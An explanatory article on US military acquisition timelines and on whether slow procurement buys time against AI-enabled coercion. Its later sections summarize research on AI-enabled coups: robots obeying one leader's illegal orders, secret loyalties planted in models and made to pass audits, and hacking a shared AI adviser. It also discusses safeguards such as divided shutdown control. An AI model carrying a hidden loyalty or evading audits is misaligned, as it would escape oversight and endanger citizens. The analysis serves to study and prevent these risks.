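# Defense acquisition timelines and efforts to speed military AI adoption

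## How the US military buys technology, and what a time buffer is

Defense acquisition is the process by which the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) specifies, funds, develops, tests and buys equipment and software for its forces. *Defense Acquisitions* (Schwartz, 2014), a Congressional Research Service overview, includes engineering, testing, deployment, upkeep and disposal in the term. The department expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programs, which take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

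Since 2015 the department has tried to shorten that time, lately with military AI in mind. It set up the Defense Innovation Unit to bring in commercial technology. It made wider use of other-transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from most federal procurement rules. It also created a separate track for software, started a drone initiative called Replicator, and in November 2025 began an overhaul of the whole buying system. Some people think slow buying endangers the country. Others see some value in the delay, because it gives courts, Congress and the public time to stop a government from using AI to coerce people. Still others doubt that the reforms change much either way. Which view is right depends largely on which parts of the process take the most time.

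### Three systems that have to line up

A new weapon or a large piece of software must go through three separate Pentagon systems. The requirements system determines what the forces need, the budget system provides the money, and the acquisition system manages the program that develops and buys it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the budget system as calendar-driven, whereas an acquisition program moves on when it passes a review. So a program manager can win approval in November and have nothing to spend because nobody asked for the money two years earlier. Sometimes the money arrives after the requirement is out of date.

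For 22 years, a joint process called JCIDS (the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System) reviewed each service's requirements. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Department of Defense to close it within 120 days, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Under their memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, each service now decides its own requirements. A council of the services' second-ranking officers ranks the main operational problems once a year, and a new board picks some of them for analysis and recommends money for them from a special reserve. The replacement process dates from 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

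This removes a layer of joint review but does less to shorten the schedule, because the new board does its work "each budget cycle", according to the memo quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025).

### From a stated need to a working unit

On the traditional route, a program goes through its stages in a fixed order. It starts when a commander or planner identifies something the forces cannot do. Staff then write a requirement that specifies details such as range, speed, accuracy and quantity. Offices can take a long time to agree on the text, and the text can be too exact. GAO lists overly prescriptive requirements among the department's persistent problems. It says the military tends to fix requirements at the outset, while leading companies let them change as engineers learn what the product can do. Fixing requirements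 early is especially awkward for AI. Lawyers at the firm Steptoe point out that a series of approvals meant to ensure quality fits badly with a technology that its makers constantly update.

Analysts next compare ways of meeting the need, from buying an existing product to designing a new one, and engineers build early prototypes to find out what works. The usual problem at this stage is immature technology. A component that works in a laboratory may fail in dust, in salt water or under jamming, and it is hard to predict how long a fix will take.

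If the idea survives, the program enters engineering and manufacturing development. Contractors finish the design and build test articles, and testers check them against the requirement. A designated official must approve the program's strategy at each major decision point. A failed test can force changes to the design, a losing bidder can protest the contract award, and Congress can reduce a year's funding.

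The last stage is production and deployment. According to the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, it can include training, a small first production run, tests in operational conditions and a decision on full-rate production. During this stage the program reaches initial operational capability, when some units have the system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. A shortage of parts or trained operators can delay that date long after the design is done. Software also needs a security approval, called the authority to operate, before it may run on a military network.

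### The budget calendar

The Defense Department's present budget system, which descends from one that Robert McNamara introduced as Secretary of Defense in 1961, has four phases. In planning, the department's policy office turns national strategy into guidance on priorities. In programming, each service proposes a five-year spending plan, and a central office of analysts reviews it. In budgeting, the comptroller's staff turn the first year of that plan into a detailed request, which usually goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February. In execution, the department spends the money, starting on 1 October, the first day of the federal fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service notes that the cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the department spends the money.

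In a hypothetical case, a unit shows in January 2026 that a new drone-control program works, and its service immediately wants to buy it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The request for fiscal year 2027 goes to the White House, a month before the demonstration |
| January 2026 | The demonstration succeeds, too late for that request |
| During 2026 | The service works the program into its plan for fiscal year 2028 |
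| December 2026 | The 2028 request goes to the White House |
| February 2027 | The President sends the request to Congress |
| 1 October 2027 | Fiscal year 2028 begins, and money is available if Congress has acted on time |
| Early February 2028 | Money is available if Congress is as late as it was for fiscal year 2026 |

The first money would arrive 21 months after a successful demonstration if all goes well, or about 25 months after if Congress passes the budget as late as it has in recent years. Even this is optimistic, because planning for 2028 was under way before the demonstration, so the service would have to remove something else from its plan to fund the drone program. If it doesn't do that by December 2026, the remaining dates in the table would slip by a year.

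Congress seldom passes the annual spending laws by 1 October. When it misses that date, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. The Defense Department operated under one in 37 of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 through 2025, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026). Between 2011 and 2025 the stopgaps averaged about 123 days a year. The standard terms forbid agencies to start activities that had no funding the year before. Since fiscal year 2010 each stopgap has also barred the Pentagon from using the money to start producing new items or raise production rates. Congress can write in exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, for named programs.

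Fiscal year 2026, for example, began on 1 October 2025 without a funding law, and parts of the government shut down for 43 days, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Congress passed a stopgap on 12 November. Funding for parts of the department lapsed again on 31 January 2026, and President Trump signed the full-year law on 3 February. By then, a program due to begin on 1 October had waited four months.

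For fiscal year 2027, Congress avoided an October shutdown by passing a stopgap funding bill. The House agreed to the Senate's version on 1 September 2026 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*), and it became law the next day. It lasts until 11 December and limits the Pentagon to $838.5 billion, against a request of $1.5 trillion. More than 150 new military programs face delays as a result, according to *Pentagon Faces Billions in Cuts as CR Delays Over 150 New Programs* (2026), a summary of reporting by Breaking Defense. In mid-November the Senate's defense spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft. A member of the committee told reporters to expect another stopgap lasting until February or March (quoted in Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to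 avoid US government shutdown looms*).

The White House has asked for anomalies for 22 Pentagon programs and says more requests will follow. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, highlights missile defense, submarines, a new battleship, and missile and counter-drone programs. Most of these are large and have powerful supporters. A small software project is less likely to get its own line in a stopgap funding bill, and new programs tend to be small. In 2024, then-Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told Congress that a six-month stopgap proposed by House Republicans would block 168 new programs worth $4.3 billion, Defense Daily reported. The average is about $26 million per program.

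The amount of delay all this causes is less certain than officials suggest. In GAO's survey of 74 acquisition programs, 36 reported effects on their schedules between 2022 and 2024, and 33 reported little or no effect of any kind. The sample does not represent all programs, and GAO warns that the available data often do not allow a precise measure. Spending records suggest some slowing. By the end of March, the military had made about 31 percent of its total research and development spending commitments in years with more than three months of stopgap funding, against about 41 percent in years with shorter stopgaps. Some of the difference is money that goes out later in the same year. The survey also covered only existing programs, while continuing resolutions do the most harm to programs that have not yet started.

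The freeze also has gaps. Money from earlier years stays usable until it expires, and a new AI feature inside an existing program may not count as a new start. Much of the AI money for fiscal year 2027 is outside the ordinary spending bill. The administration put about $103 billion for "next-generation technology and autonomy", including AI and low-cost autonomous systems, into a separate request that Congress would have to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Ending the stopgap would not by itself fund those programs. CSIS reports that the House's budget plan allowed $60 billion of the $350 billion requested for defense through reconciliation.

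### Six pathways

In January 2020 the department sorted its buying into six tracks, together called the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, so that managers could fit the rules to what they were buying. The framework is still in force and was last revised in April 2026.

- Urgent capability acquisition is for forces that face an unforeseen threat. The aim is to plan within weeks, build within months and field within two years, according to the Professional Services Council's *DoD's Transformational Adaptive Acquisition Framework*, from a contractors' trade association.
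- The middle tier of acquisition is for prototypes that could soon go to the field and for quick production of proven technology, and programs should finish within five years.
- Major capability acquisition is the full sequence of stages, for things like ships, aircraft and large missile programs.
- Software acquisition has only two phases, planning and execution, as the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* sets out, and programs on it deliver in frequent small releases.
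- Defense business systems covers the software behind pay, accounting, supply and other administration.
- Acquisition of services covers work that the department pays others to do, such as maintenance or technical support.

A program can combine pathways or move from one to another. In March 2025 Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred one for software inside weapons as well.

A pathway is a set of management rules, not a type of contract, so the manager of a middle-tier program might sign an ordinary procurement contract or an other-transaction agreement. A fast pathway also does not come with its own money. Middle-tier programs were exempt from JCIDS long before Hegseth abolished it, but they still needed a line in the budget.

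### The valley of death

The move from a working prototype to funded production and routine use is called transition. Many projects fail at this stage, which people in the business call the valley of death.

Part of the cause is how Congress divides the money. Research and development funds, which typically last two years, pay for prototypes. Procurement funds, which typically last three, pay for production. A third kind, which typically lasts one year, pays for day-to-day operations. An innovation office can pay for a prototype with money it already has. The service that would buy a thousand copies needs procurement money, and to have it ready, it must ask before anyone knows whether the prototype works. If it asks early, it may have to defend money for something that failed. If it waits for the result, it faces a gap of about two years, like the drone-control program in the table. A large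 contractor can keep its engineers busy on other work during that gap, but a start-up with one product may run out of cash or lose interest in the military as a customer.

Prototypes can also stall because the technology is not ready. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that the programs it reviewed were ending without a capability the forces could field. Seven of a group of eight programs still on the pathway had technologies that needed more development. These programs are among the department's most expensive, so they are weak evidence about start-ups, but they suggest that a faster budget would not get every stalled prototype into the field.

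### The time buffer

AI-enabled coercion, as the term is used here, means a small group using AI systems to force others to obey, above all through armed or policing power that no longer needs many willing people. If checks such as courts and legislatures are to prevent it, they have to act before the systems are in use. The time buffer measures how much room they have:

buffer = fielding lag − (time to notice + time to respond)

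The fielding lag is the time between an AI capability existing and a government fielding it for coercion. The other two terms are the time that institutions that check the government need to find out what is happening, and the time they then need to respond effectively, such as by passing a law, winning an injunction or cutting off funding. The clock starts when the capability first exists.

As a hypothetical example, suppose software that can direct armed drones to break up a crowd works today, and a government would need six years to field it. If the checks need two years to notice and three more to respond, the buffer is one year. If the fielding lag falls to two years, the buffer is minus three years, meaning the government has the software in use three years before the law catches up. Either faster checks or slower buying would restore the buffer. Even a positive buffer doesn't guarantee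 a response, since a legislature with five years to act may still do nothing.

The terms are linked. The yearly budget request is one way outsiders learn about a new program, often many months before any money is spent. A buying route that skips the request can therefore shrink the buffer in two ways, by shortening the fielding lag and by lengthening the time to notice.

"Fielding lag" is a loose phrase, and arguments about military AI often confuse four different lags. News coverage tends to focus on the time to contract award. When the Pentagon signs an agreement with an AI company within weeks, it may be a real gain in speed, but soldiers don't yet have the new technology when the contract is signed.

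First delivery comes later, and it may mean only a few dozen drones in a warehouse. Use at scale takes longer still. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?*, by Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, stresses that after new systems arrive, the services still have to change doctrine, training, personnel, facilities and policy before they have full operational capability. Faster contracting does not speed up those changes, so if training is the bottleneck, cutting ten months from the contracting process may not bring forward the date of real use at all.

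The remaining lag is the time it takes to use a system for a new purpose. Once the forces own a surveillance drone or a program that picks out targets, they can use it on a different set of people without a new requirement, budget line or production decision. The change may take only an order and some retraining. Procurement delay can't prevent it at that point, so the only remaining obstacles are the law and the refusal of the people who get the order.

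The right lag to use in the formula depends on the kind of coercion. Suppressing a whole country would presumably require using the technology at scale, but tracking a few hundred journalists might require only a first delivery, or a tool bought years ago for another purpose. A single average, such as GAO's 12 years, therefore can't be the right lag for every case.

The disagreement over faster buying is then about whether shortening these lags removes a protection. Those who see slow buying as the danger can answer that it removes very little, or that falling behind a foreign rival would do more harm. Those who value the delay have to show that people would actually use the time for checks. If the reforms barely change when the military starts using the technology, as the doubters expect, they won't remove much protection or save much time.

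## The case for buying military AI faster

People who want the Pentagon to buy AI faster mostly point to the threat from a foreign rival, usually China. They argue that if China's forces get useful AI well before American forces do, the United States may fail to deter a war, or may lose it. Officials in both parties hold this view.

Kathleen Hicks, deputy defense secretary under President Biden, launched the Replicator drone initiative in 2023. In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, say the main motive was to deter aggression while China's military advances rapidly. They think the Pentagon's two-year planning and budgeting cycle does not suit that contest. The Trump administration dropped many of its predecessor's initiatives, but its defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Replicator to Congress and made speed the theme of his own overhaul of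 weapons buying. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said in November 2025, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. He used the word "speed" more than 25 times in that one-hour speech, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth: Pentagon ‘Fundamentally Reshaping’ Weapons Buying Process*.

The House and Senate armed services committees both had bills pending at the time to speed up weapons buying. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, had already proposed spending $5 billion a year on Replicator's approach, ten times what the initiative had spent by then.

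Congress agrees less about who should control the money. In July 2023 the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to letting the Pentagon start programs outside the yearly budget. It wrote that blanket permission "would undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress". The committee added that Congress already approves most requests to start programs mid-year, and that the Pentagon had not fully used the flexibility it had.

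### Why delay is supposed to cost lives

Advocates of faster buying argue that rivals field new technology faster than the United States does. Commercial AI goes out of date within months, they say, but the Pentagon fixes its requirements years before delivery, so it often ends up with obsolete systems. In their view, this leaves its forces with worse equipment than they could have had, which weakens deterrence and leads to more deaths if war comes anyway.

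The Pentagon's own experience gives some support to the claim about obsolete systems. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that older programs kept troops away from developers and too often produced things that were "obsolete upon arrival". Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, contrasts these programs with Project Maven, which began in 2017 to pick out threats in drone video. Its engineers worked next to the analysts who would use the software. Stanley credits its descendant, the Maven Smart System, with cutting the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours during the 2026 campaign against Iran.

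That comes from an official praising his own office's product, but an outside analyst partly agrees. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but that this brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights.

Commercial AI ages quickly. When the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025, it offered only Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2026). By the following September it also offered Grok and ChatGPT (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). If officials had written one model into a formal requirement and then waited two years for the money, they would have received a two-year-old product. This is a good reason for contracts that allow constant updates, but a weaker reason to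 buy early, since a buyer who waits a year also gets a better model.

Hegseth wants the military to accept imperfect equipment sooner and improve it in use. He said that work that used to take three to eight years, including setting requirements, could be done within a year. The department's January 2026 AI strategy takes the same approach. It gave every military department, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to name at least three AI projects to follow the strategy's lead projects, and leaders rank the efforts by speed and impact. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) notes that deploying this quickly carries a safety risk.

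Reformers think waiting is riskier than buying quickly. Hegseth said the department will have failed if troops die "because we took too long to get them what we needed". Stanley points to Ukraine, which makes millions of drones a year, many for under $1,000, and quickly develops new designs in response to battlefield problems. He argues that a military that fires a multimillion-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone will lose that exchange however good the missile is.

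### The armored trucks of the Iraq war

The best evidence that delay leads to deaths comes from the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), a truck with heavy armor and a V-shaped underside to protect its crew from buried bombs. In February 2005, Marine commanders urgently requested better-protected vehicles, and the Marine Corps responded with up-armored Humvees. Commanders kept asking for something stronger over the next 18 months. The Corps did not sign the contract that produced the program's first 144 MRAPs until November 2006.

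Officials later put the casualty rate at 6 percent for MRAPs and 22 percent for up-armored Humvees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP)* (2009). The MRAP rate was nearly three-quarters lower, although units may have used the two vehicles on different roads and missions.

Once the Corps had decided what it wanted, the program moved very fast. Michael Sullivan of GAO described how in testimony to a House panel in October 2009. The Corps, which bought the vehicles for all the services, limited its requirements to what existing technology could meet. It gave contracts to nine companies and ordered at least four vehicles from each for testing. It placed larger orders as vehicles passed blast and driving tests, and it ordered thousands before operational testing had begun. The companies delivered the vehicles without radios and other mission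 equipment, which the government installed.

In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made mine-resistant MRAP vehicles the department's top priority. A special rating put their contracts ahead of others, and some companies bought steel at their own risk before they had orders. Manufacturers had built 10 vehicles by the end of February 2007 and 6,935 by the end of March 2008.

Sullivan called the approach successful and thought other programs could also use proven technology, minimal requirements, competition and a government role in final assembly. They could not copy the top-priority rating or the nearly unlimited money, about $22.7 billion, most of it from supplemental spending bills outside the regular budget. The haste also left the military with trucks that handled poorly off road, a fleet from several makers that was hard to maintain, and operating costs that were still unknown in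 2009.

Thomas Miller, who had managed the program for the Marine Corps, was more doubtful. In Defense AT&L (2010), a magazine for the acquisition workforce, he argued that MRAP was not a model for reform because most programs could not repeat its combination of steady support from the top and an almost unlimited budget. Suitable trucks also already existed. SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009) points out that the United States was lucky South Africa had developed the technology. Miller warned that a military that bought only mature products would cut itself off from the technology it needs for future wars. He suggested a separate, faster process for truly urgent needs, much like the Pentagon's current urgent pathway.

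Hicks and Sherman also call MRAP an exception and add that it involved no emerging technology. Some military AI resembles the MRAP trucks more than that suggests, because several companies already sell commercial language models. A drone swarm that has to coordinate itself under jamming is much harder to buy.

War also made the MRAP program urgent, and reformers want the same urgency for military AI in peacetime. Steckler expects the obstacles to military AI to be hard to remove quickly "without an existential motivator", and thinks a total war with an equally powerful adversary would reduce most of them, but not all.

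Another problem with the precedent is that much of the delay came from choosing the wrong vehicle, which faster contracting would not have fixed. The trucks reached initial operational capability in October 2007, about 33 months after the first request, and 21 of those months passed before the November 2006 contract.

### How fast China fields military AI

Claims that China is faster often include a number. In 2022 Major General Cameron Holt, who ran contracting for the Air Force, said China was getting new equipment "five to six times" faster than the United States, as reported in The War Zone's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official*. He introduced the figure with "I would tell you anecdotally", according to Lofgren (2022), in *China’s weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States*. The same ratio appears in a CSIS report cited in the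 South China Morning Post's *Pentagon needs to become more nimble to counter China threat*, but there it refers to the pace of Chinese investment in munitions and other weapons. Neither figure is about AI, and an investment rate does not measure how long a new system takes to reach a unit.

Autonomous drones at a Chinese military parade in September 2025 also led Pentagon officials to conclude that the U.S. was behind, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. But drones shown in a parade may be prototypes, and The War Zone's *Can U.S. Intel Keep Up With China's Tsunami Of Weapons Developments?* advises against either exaggerating or dismissing what China displays.

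The most useful independent work is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and closely read a large subset. These included requests for targeting aids, tools to find American ships and submarines, deepfake generators and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of these requests had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months.

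Comparing those months with GAO's average of 12 years for major American programs would be a mistake. The Chinese documents are requests, many of them probably for experiments, and the researchers found no major weapons among them. The collection also excludes classified work. A fairer American comparison is the prototype agreement, which Stanley says his office can now award in as little as 45 days. But that is only the time to a signature, while the Chinese figure is a deadline that the supplier may not have met. Probasco and colleagues think China's quick prototyping should push American leaders toward acquisition reform. Their evidence supports a warning about how China experiments, but it can't show that Chinese units get working AI sooner.

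Contract awards are slightly stronger evidence of adoption than requests. In a CSET study of 338 suppliers of AI to the Chinese military, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and those firms won 764 contracts. So the Chinese military has found a way to buy from newer commercial companies, which the Pentagon has long wanted to do. It is also adopting commercial language models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

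China's military also faces many obstacles to adopting AI, though. In February 2026 it banned a private IT company from bidding for a year because the company had submitted falsified documents, an offense that *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes as fairly common. Unreliable systems and shortages of good data and talent hold back AI for command, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. In a review of 59 journal articles, CSET found that many Chinese defense experts writing between 2020 and 2022 worried that their military trailed the American one in fielding AI. That evidence is now old, and Chinese AI has improved a great deal since.

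Stanley testified to Congress that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that their adversaries can win only by controlling the means of producing AI. If he is right, the first step of the reformers' argument is wrong, at least for AI.

Reformers can argue for speed without measuring a gap with China. They can say that China keeps its real progress secret, that proof might come only in a war, and that a country with a lead should try to keep it. This is a reasonable case for precaution, but it is weaker than one based on a measured gap, and it gives little guidance on how much oversight or testing to give up to field systems a year sooner.

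### The answer to fears of abuse at home

Some people worry less about China than about their own government using military AI against its citizens. A reformer can answer that safeguards other than slow procurement have prevented this. The law limits what troops may do at home, commanders are responsible for the orders they give, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. Delay is a cruder safeguard because it holds up a system that protects a base from drones for as long as one that tracks protesters, and it does nothing about equipment the forces already own. A democracy that arms slowly may also face coercion by a foreign state whose courts and voters can't restrain it.

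Pentagon officials have used similar reasoning against calls to slow AI down. In September 2026 the department's top AI officer, the post Stanley held, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). When some people called for a six-month pause in 2023, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under Biden, flatly rejected the idea (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). Both men were talking about a slowdown in AI generally, so someone could agree with them and still want Congress to approve each new armed system before the Pentagon buys it.

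Delay is a blunt tool, but this answer assumes the better safeguards are working. GAO found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Voters and legislators also need information, and in November 2026 experts were urging Stanley's former office, renamed on President Trump's orders, to release the kind it used to publish (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

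AI could weaken command responsibility more directly than any other safeguard, because command responsibility depends partly on officers who can refuse an unlawful order. The National Bureau of Asian Research suggests that China's leaders might use AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. An American president could also use it to bypass reluctant ones.

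## The case that procurement delay protects against coercion

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a long report from the Oxford research organization Forethought, is about the fear that a leader could use AI to get around reluctant officers. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. In an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Tom Davidson put the chance of this happening in the United States at about 10 percent, though he called the number "very made up".

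The case that procurement delay protects against coercion is an inference from the report, which is about who controls AI and doesn't argue for slow weapons buying. If military AI arrives slowly, leaders will depend for longer on soldiers, who can refuse orders, and lawmakers and engineers will have more time to prepare safeguards.

### People who can refuse

Even a dictator needs other people to collect taxes and guard the streets. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2025, quoted the old saying that "no person rules alone". Davidson and colleagues think this dependence has been a crucial check on power, because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders they consider illegal or wrong. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President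 Nixon. A third official did fire him, but the refusals alerted the public. Refusals can therefore also help courts and legislatures notice a problem sooner.

Refusal is not reliable everywhere. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, and some needed very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson explained this to AXRP using an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so each one does what he expects the others to do. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them. If no one contradicts them, soldiers expect each other to go along with the coup, and so they do.

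Davidson says American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too, so a president who wanted their help to stay in power illegally would have great trouble getting it. He mentions President Trump's friction with the military over helping to deter protests.

Machines that replaced soldiers would have no such expectations unless someone built them in. The plotter also would not need all of them to obey. Davidson thinks 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

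### Three risk factors, and which ones need military fielding

Davidson and colleagues say that singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access would make such a coup more likely. "Loyalty" here means only that an AI system puts one person's orders or interests ahead of everyone else's.

A system with singular loyalty is openly loyal to one person. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander in chief. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Davidson thinks existing law might allow this. He says the Constitution is clearly designed to limit a president's control of the army, but the framers made no provision for robots.

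An AI system with a secret loyalty seems to serve the institution that bought it but actually works for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. If AI does most of that company's research, the executive could order one generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next, until the loyalty reached AI in weapons. Davidson questions how easy this would be, because the armed forces would have hundreds of different AI systems in different equipment, and contractors and military security staff, who already worry about Chinese spies, might well discover the loyalty.

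Exclusive access means a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else and can use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

"AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, describes its three risk factors (singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access) as requiring AI far more advanced than anything that existed at the time. Singular and secret loyalties also require institutions such as the military or the civil service to have deployed AI, but exclusive access does not, which limits what slow procurement could prevent.

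| Route to a coup | What would happen | Must the military already use AI widely? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military robots obey one leader, even when his orders are illegal | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Systems that passed their security tests obey someone outside the chain of command | Yes |
| Hacking | An attacker with superior tools disables some military AI and takes over the rest | Yes |
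| Secret build-out | A company or official uses AI to design and manufacture a private force | No |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | Plotters use AI for strategy, surveillance and propaganda | Not necessarily |

Slow procurement can delay a takeover that uses the military's own machines. It can't stop a company from building a force in secret, and it doesn't affect surveillance software that a civilian agency already owns. It might also make a private force more dangerous, because the company's technology would keep improving while the military's stayed the same.

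In one scenario for a conventional coup, most military personnel use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell every user that the armed forces support the coup. By Singh's logic, this could work without armed robots. The plot would be harder to carry out if officers used several advisers, and the Pentagon's chatbot platform already offers models from three companies.

### From a fear of haste to a case for delay

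Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about full autonomy, but expect competition between countries to overcome much of it. In a war, or under the threat of one, leaders may see a badly vetted weapon as the lesser evil. They may also dismiss warnings about coups as speculation.

The paper treats procurement as both a tool and a risk. Governments can write safeguards into their contracts and buy AI from several independent suppliers. But a head of state or a general could also abuse the buying process to equip a personal guard. A footnote on that danger cites the Defense Innovation Unit's projects as an example of military buying with less oversight.

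They want safeguards to be ready by the time AI could help with a coup, but they don't recommend buying slowly. Davidson comes closest to arguing for a wait in the AXRP interview, where he says that automating the army will settle in advance which side it supports in a constitutional crisis, and that people should think very carefully before doing it. Elsewhere in the interview he is doubtful about delay, and worries that refusing to sell AI to autocracies would be "just a delaying tactic", because China would eventually sell them its own.

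The case for delay needs more than evidence that haste is dangerous. One possible benefit of delay is that it keeps human soldiers in their jobs, which helps even if no one else does anything. If robots able to replace riot troops reached units in 2036 instead of 2030, then for those six years a president who wanted to break up a peaceful crowd by force would still have to find people willing to do it.

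Delay also gives people time to prepare safeguards, but this benefit is easy to overrate. Haste is dangerous because people skip checks, but a slower process doesn't necessarily add any. The hypothetical drone-control software, for example, waits 21 months for its first funding and gets no extra tests for hidden loyalties during that time.

Delay might still help a little. Davidson suggests that AI companies send a copy of each model to a secure outside site, where investigators could examine it years later with better methods. An executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model would run a lasting risk of exposure. The older a model is when it first controls a weapon, the more likely it is that someone has already found the loyalty. But the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for military systems to adopt the latest technology within weeks, according to the security magazine Inkstick.

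If a few battalions can carry out a coup, the important fielding date is when one leader controls the first capable robot units, which could come long before robots make up most of the army. Coups in Dahomey are a poor guide to Washington, where other troops and the public would be much less likely to stand aside. Still, the slow spread of a technology through the whole force may give less protection than it seems to.

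### Safeguards that could replace delay

If the military could buy AI that was as hard to misuse as human soldiers, slow procurement would add little protection and still have all the drawbacks reformers complain about. Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards meant to make AI that hard to misuse.

One proposal is that military AI should follow the law and sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal. Current systems just follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for staying within the law. Changing this would be hard. A system that followed the letter of the law might accept a loophole that human soldiers wouldn't take seriously, and a leader with a powerful AI adviser could search for one. AI systems would also tend to know less than soldiers about their situation, so they would be easier to deceive. If engineers trained them to defer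 completely to a court, the court could stage a coup. Davidson tentatively suggests that the system predict what Supreme Court justices would decide if they were acting in good faith.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that machines might follow the law too well. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson thought this was a good question and said that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much. He added that he hadn't thought much about how often breaking the law has done good.

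Another proposed safeguard, which relies less on the machines' judgment, is to divide control so that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Davidson describes a robot that runs on one company's AI while another company's AI can shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. Commanders may not like this, because a mistaken shutdown in battle could get people killed.

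The proposed safeguards also include audits for hidden loyalties, strong protection against tampering during training, and tests in which outsiders try to defeat the whole system. The audits seem the least ready. Davidson told AXRP that many researchers study AI that develops bad goals by accident, but very few work on detecting loyalties that someone has hidden on purpose. Hidden loyalties are harder to detect because the culprit can train the system to pass the tests.

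Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they think some, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, would be beyond one person's power to remove. Such terms need suppliers who will insist on them, however. A critic in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that Pentagon policy now rewards vendors that impose fewer constraints, even though the department can't independently verify what any of them deliver.

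Most of the safeguards can't yet replace delay, and the need to develop them is a reason to want more time. Divided control may be an exception, since it seems to depend more on contracts and engineering than on new research.

### A protection that an order can remove

The Pentagon's delays can protect civilians, although nobody designed them to do so. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) describes how early laser-guided bombs and the Navy's first attempts at networked battle management were technically workable well before the forces used them widely. Long testing, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine held them back. Nobody has a duty to preserve such accidental delays, and the people best placed to end them are the president and the defense secretary, who are also among the people the delays would need to restrain.

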